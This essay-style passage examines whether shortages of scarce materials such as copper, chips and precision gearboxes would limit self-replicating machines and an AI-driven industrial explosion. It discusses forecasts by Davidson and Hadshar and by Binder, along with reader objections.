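Suppose a machine needs one unit each of two materials to build a copy of itself. One region has 100 units of the first material and 1 of the second, and another region has the reverse. Machines that use only local material can build one copy in each region, or 2 in all. If they can ship material between the regions, they can build 101. Local shortages can therefore limit replication even when the planet as a whole has the materials in the right proportions.

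According to the post, machines could transport materials, but they would then need roads, vehicles and central factories, so there would be little point in making them microscopic. This is a good objection to a uniform film of tiny machines, but a much weaker one to self-replication in general, since a system with roads and factories can still build more of itself.

Several readers replied that the machines need not have a fixed recipe. One pointed out that instructions for many environments take up little data, so each machine could carry all of them and build whichever version suited its surroundings. Another suggested that tiny replicators would only start the process, then build larger tools to do most of the work.

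The post's author answered that storing a design is easy only if the design exists. No one knows how to build complex molecular machinery mostly from silicon and oxygen, without hydrogen or nitrogen, and trace elements would also vary from place to place. One reader thought silicon-based chemistry might work at high temperatures, but gave no design.

Self-replicating machines that could adapt to the available materials would avoid much of the limit set by the scarcest input, but nobody knows how far they could adapt. Even two workable recipes would help, for the same reason that two plankton species with different needs can use up both nutrients in the water. But the machines would still need a supply of any element that every recipe requires.

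### What forecasts of rapid growth assume

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that once AI can do human work, robots could build factories that build more robots. They estimate that the number of robots might at first double in about a year, and that better technology could eventually shorten the doubling time to weeks or days.

They mostly leave minerals out of their analysis. Their main growth calculation ignores resource limits for simplicity, and in a footnote they call these limits an important subject for further research but guess that they won't be the bottleneck. They reason that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people became more efficient, found substitutes or improved mining.

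One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that for most of history, people lived at the limit of what their land could feed, and that populations would have grown much faster if good land had been unlimited. Another argued that the prices of energy and raw materials would soar once the robot factories needed large amounts of them.

The first objection is strong. Even Freethink's *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*, an essay against worries about scarcity, describes land as a constraint on growth until the Industrial Revolution. It also says that the economist William Stanley Jevons warned in 1865 that Britain would run out of cheap coal, and that he saw no solution in other sources of energy. He was wrong about the substitutes, but industry took many decades to replace coal, and a population of machines that doubles every year would have far less time.

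The objection about prices is a weaker argument for a cap, because high prices also lead people to open poorer mines and look for substitutes. High prices would still slow the robots down, by an amount that depends on raw materials' share of the cost.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how many robots the Earth could support, and they expect energy to set the limit. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered humanoid robots that used 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them. If each contained just one kilogram of copper, together they would need 100 billion tonnes, 20 times what geologists expect to find in deposits. Their iron would also exceed known ore resources, but iron has no mineralogical barrier, so machines could get it from ordinary rock at a moderate cost. The estimate works only if the robots use very little copper or someone extracts it from common rock. Using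 very little seems feasible because aluminium conducts well, but the assumption that energy runs out before materials still depends on substitution.

Binder examined minerals in more detail. Taking poorer ores into account lowered the growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02. The main reason, according to Binder (2026) in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is that mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Binder expects oil to be the only resource that truly runs short, and estimates that replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would slow growth but not stop it.

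The metal-by-metal estimates behind this are rough. Binder notes that AI helped heavily with the appendices and that they are less polished than the rest of the paper. In them, Binder estimates that mining copper would cost 3.3 times as much as today in an economy ten times the present size, but warns that the method probably breaks down at that scale. Such an economy would need more copper than all known and expected deposits contain, so the warning deserves more weight than the estimate.

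A more basic problem is that the model counts inputs in dollars and groups them into about 400 industries, so it treats a dollar's worth of one product as interchangeable with a dollar's worth of any other from the same industry. If the machines lost a cheap but essential metal, the model would show a negligible drop in output, while the law of the minimum would predict a complete stop. A shortage of magnets stopped car factories in this way in 2025. Binder's result is therefore good evidence that having to mine poorer ores wouldn't stop the machines, but weak evidence that losing a single input wouldn't.

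Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this problem about chips. One thought advanced chip production was likely to become the bottleneck after a few doublings, because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder doubted this, since chips are a small part of the capital the machines need and expanding the industry's production can make up for long lead times. But Binder acknowledged that the model might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Another reader suggested that factories could expand production of older, simpler chips much more easily than production of the newest ones.

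Studies of present-day industry also find the tightest limits in manufactured parts and processing. *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026) predicts that power infrastructure, electrical equipment and mineral processing will be the main constraints on building AI data centres. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that most robot components do not currently limit production. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a joint slowly and with great force.

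The world's supply of these gearboxes would allow about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly 30 times the number built in 2025. Robot production has recently been doubling every six months, and at that pace would reach the limit in about two and a half years. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. The gearboxes are made mostly of steel, so the time it takes to build more gearbox factories would limit robot production.
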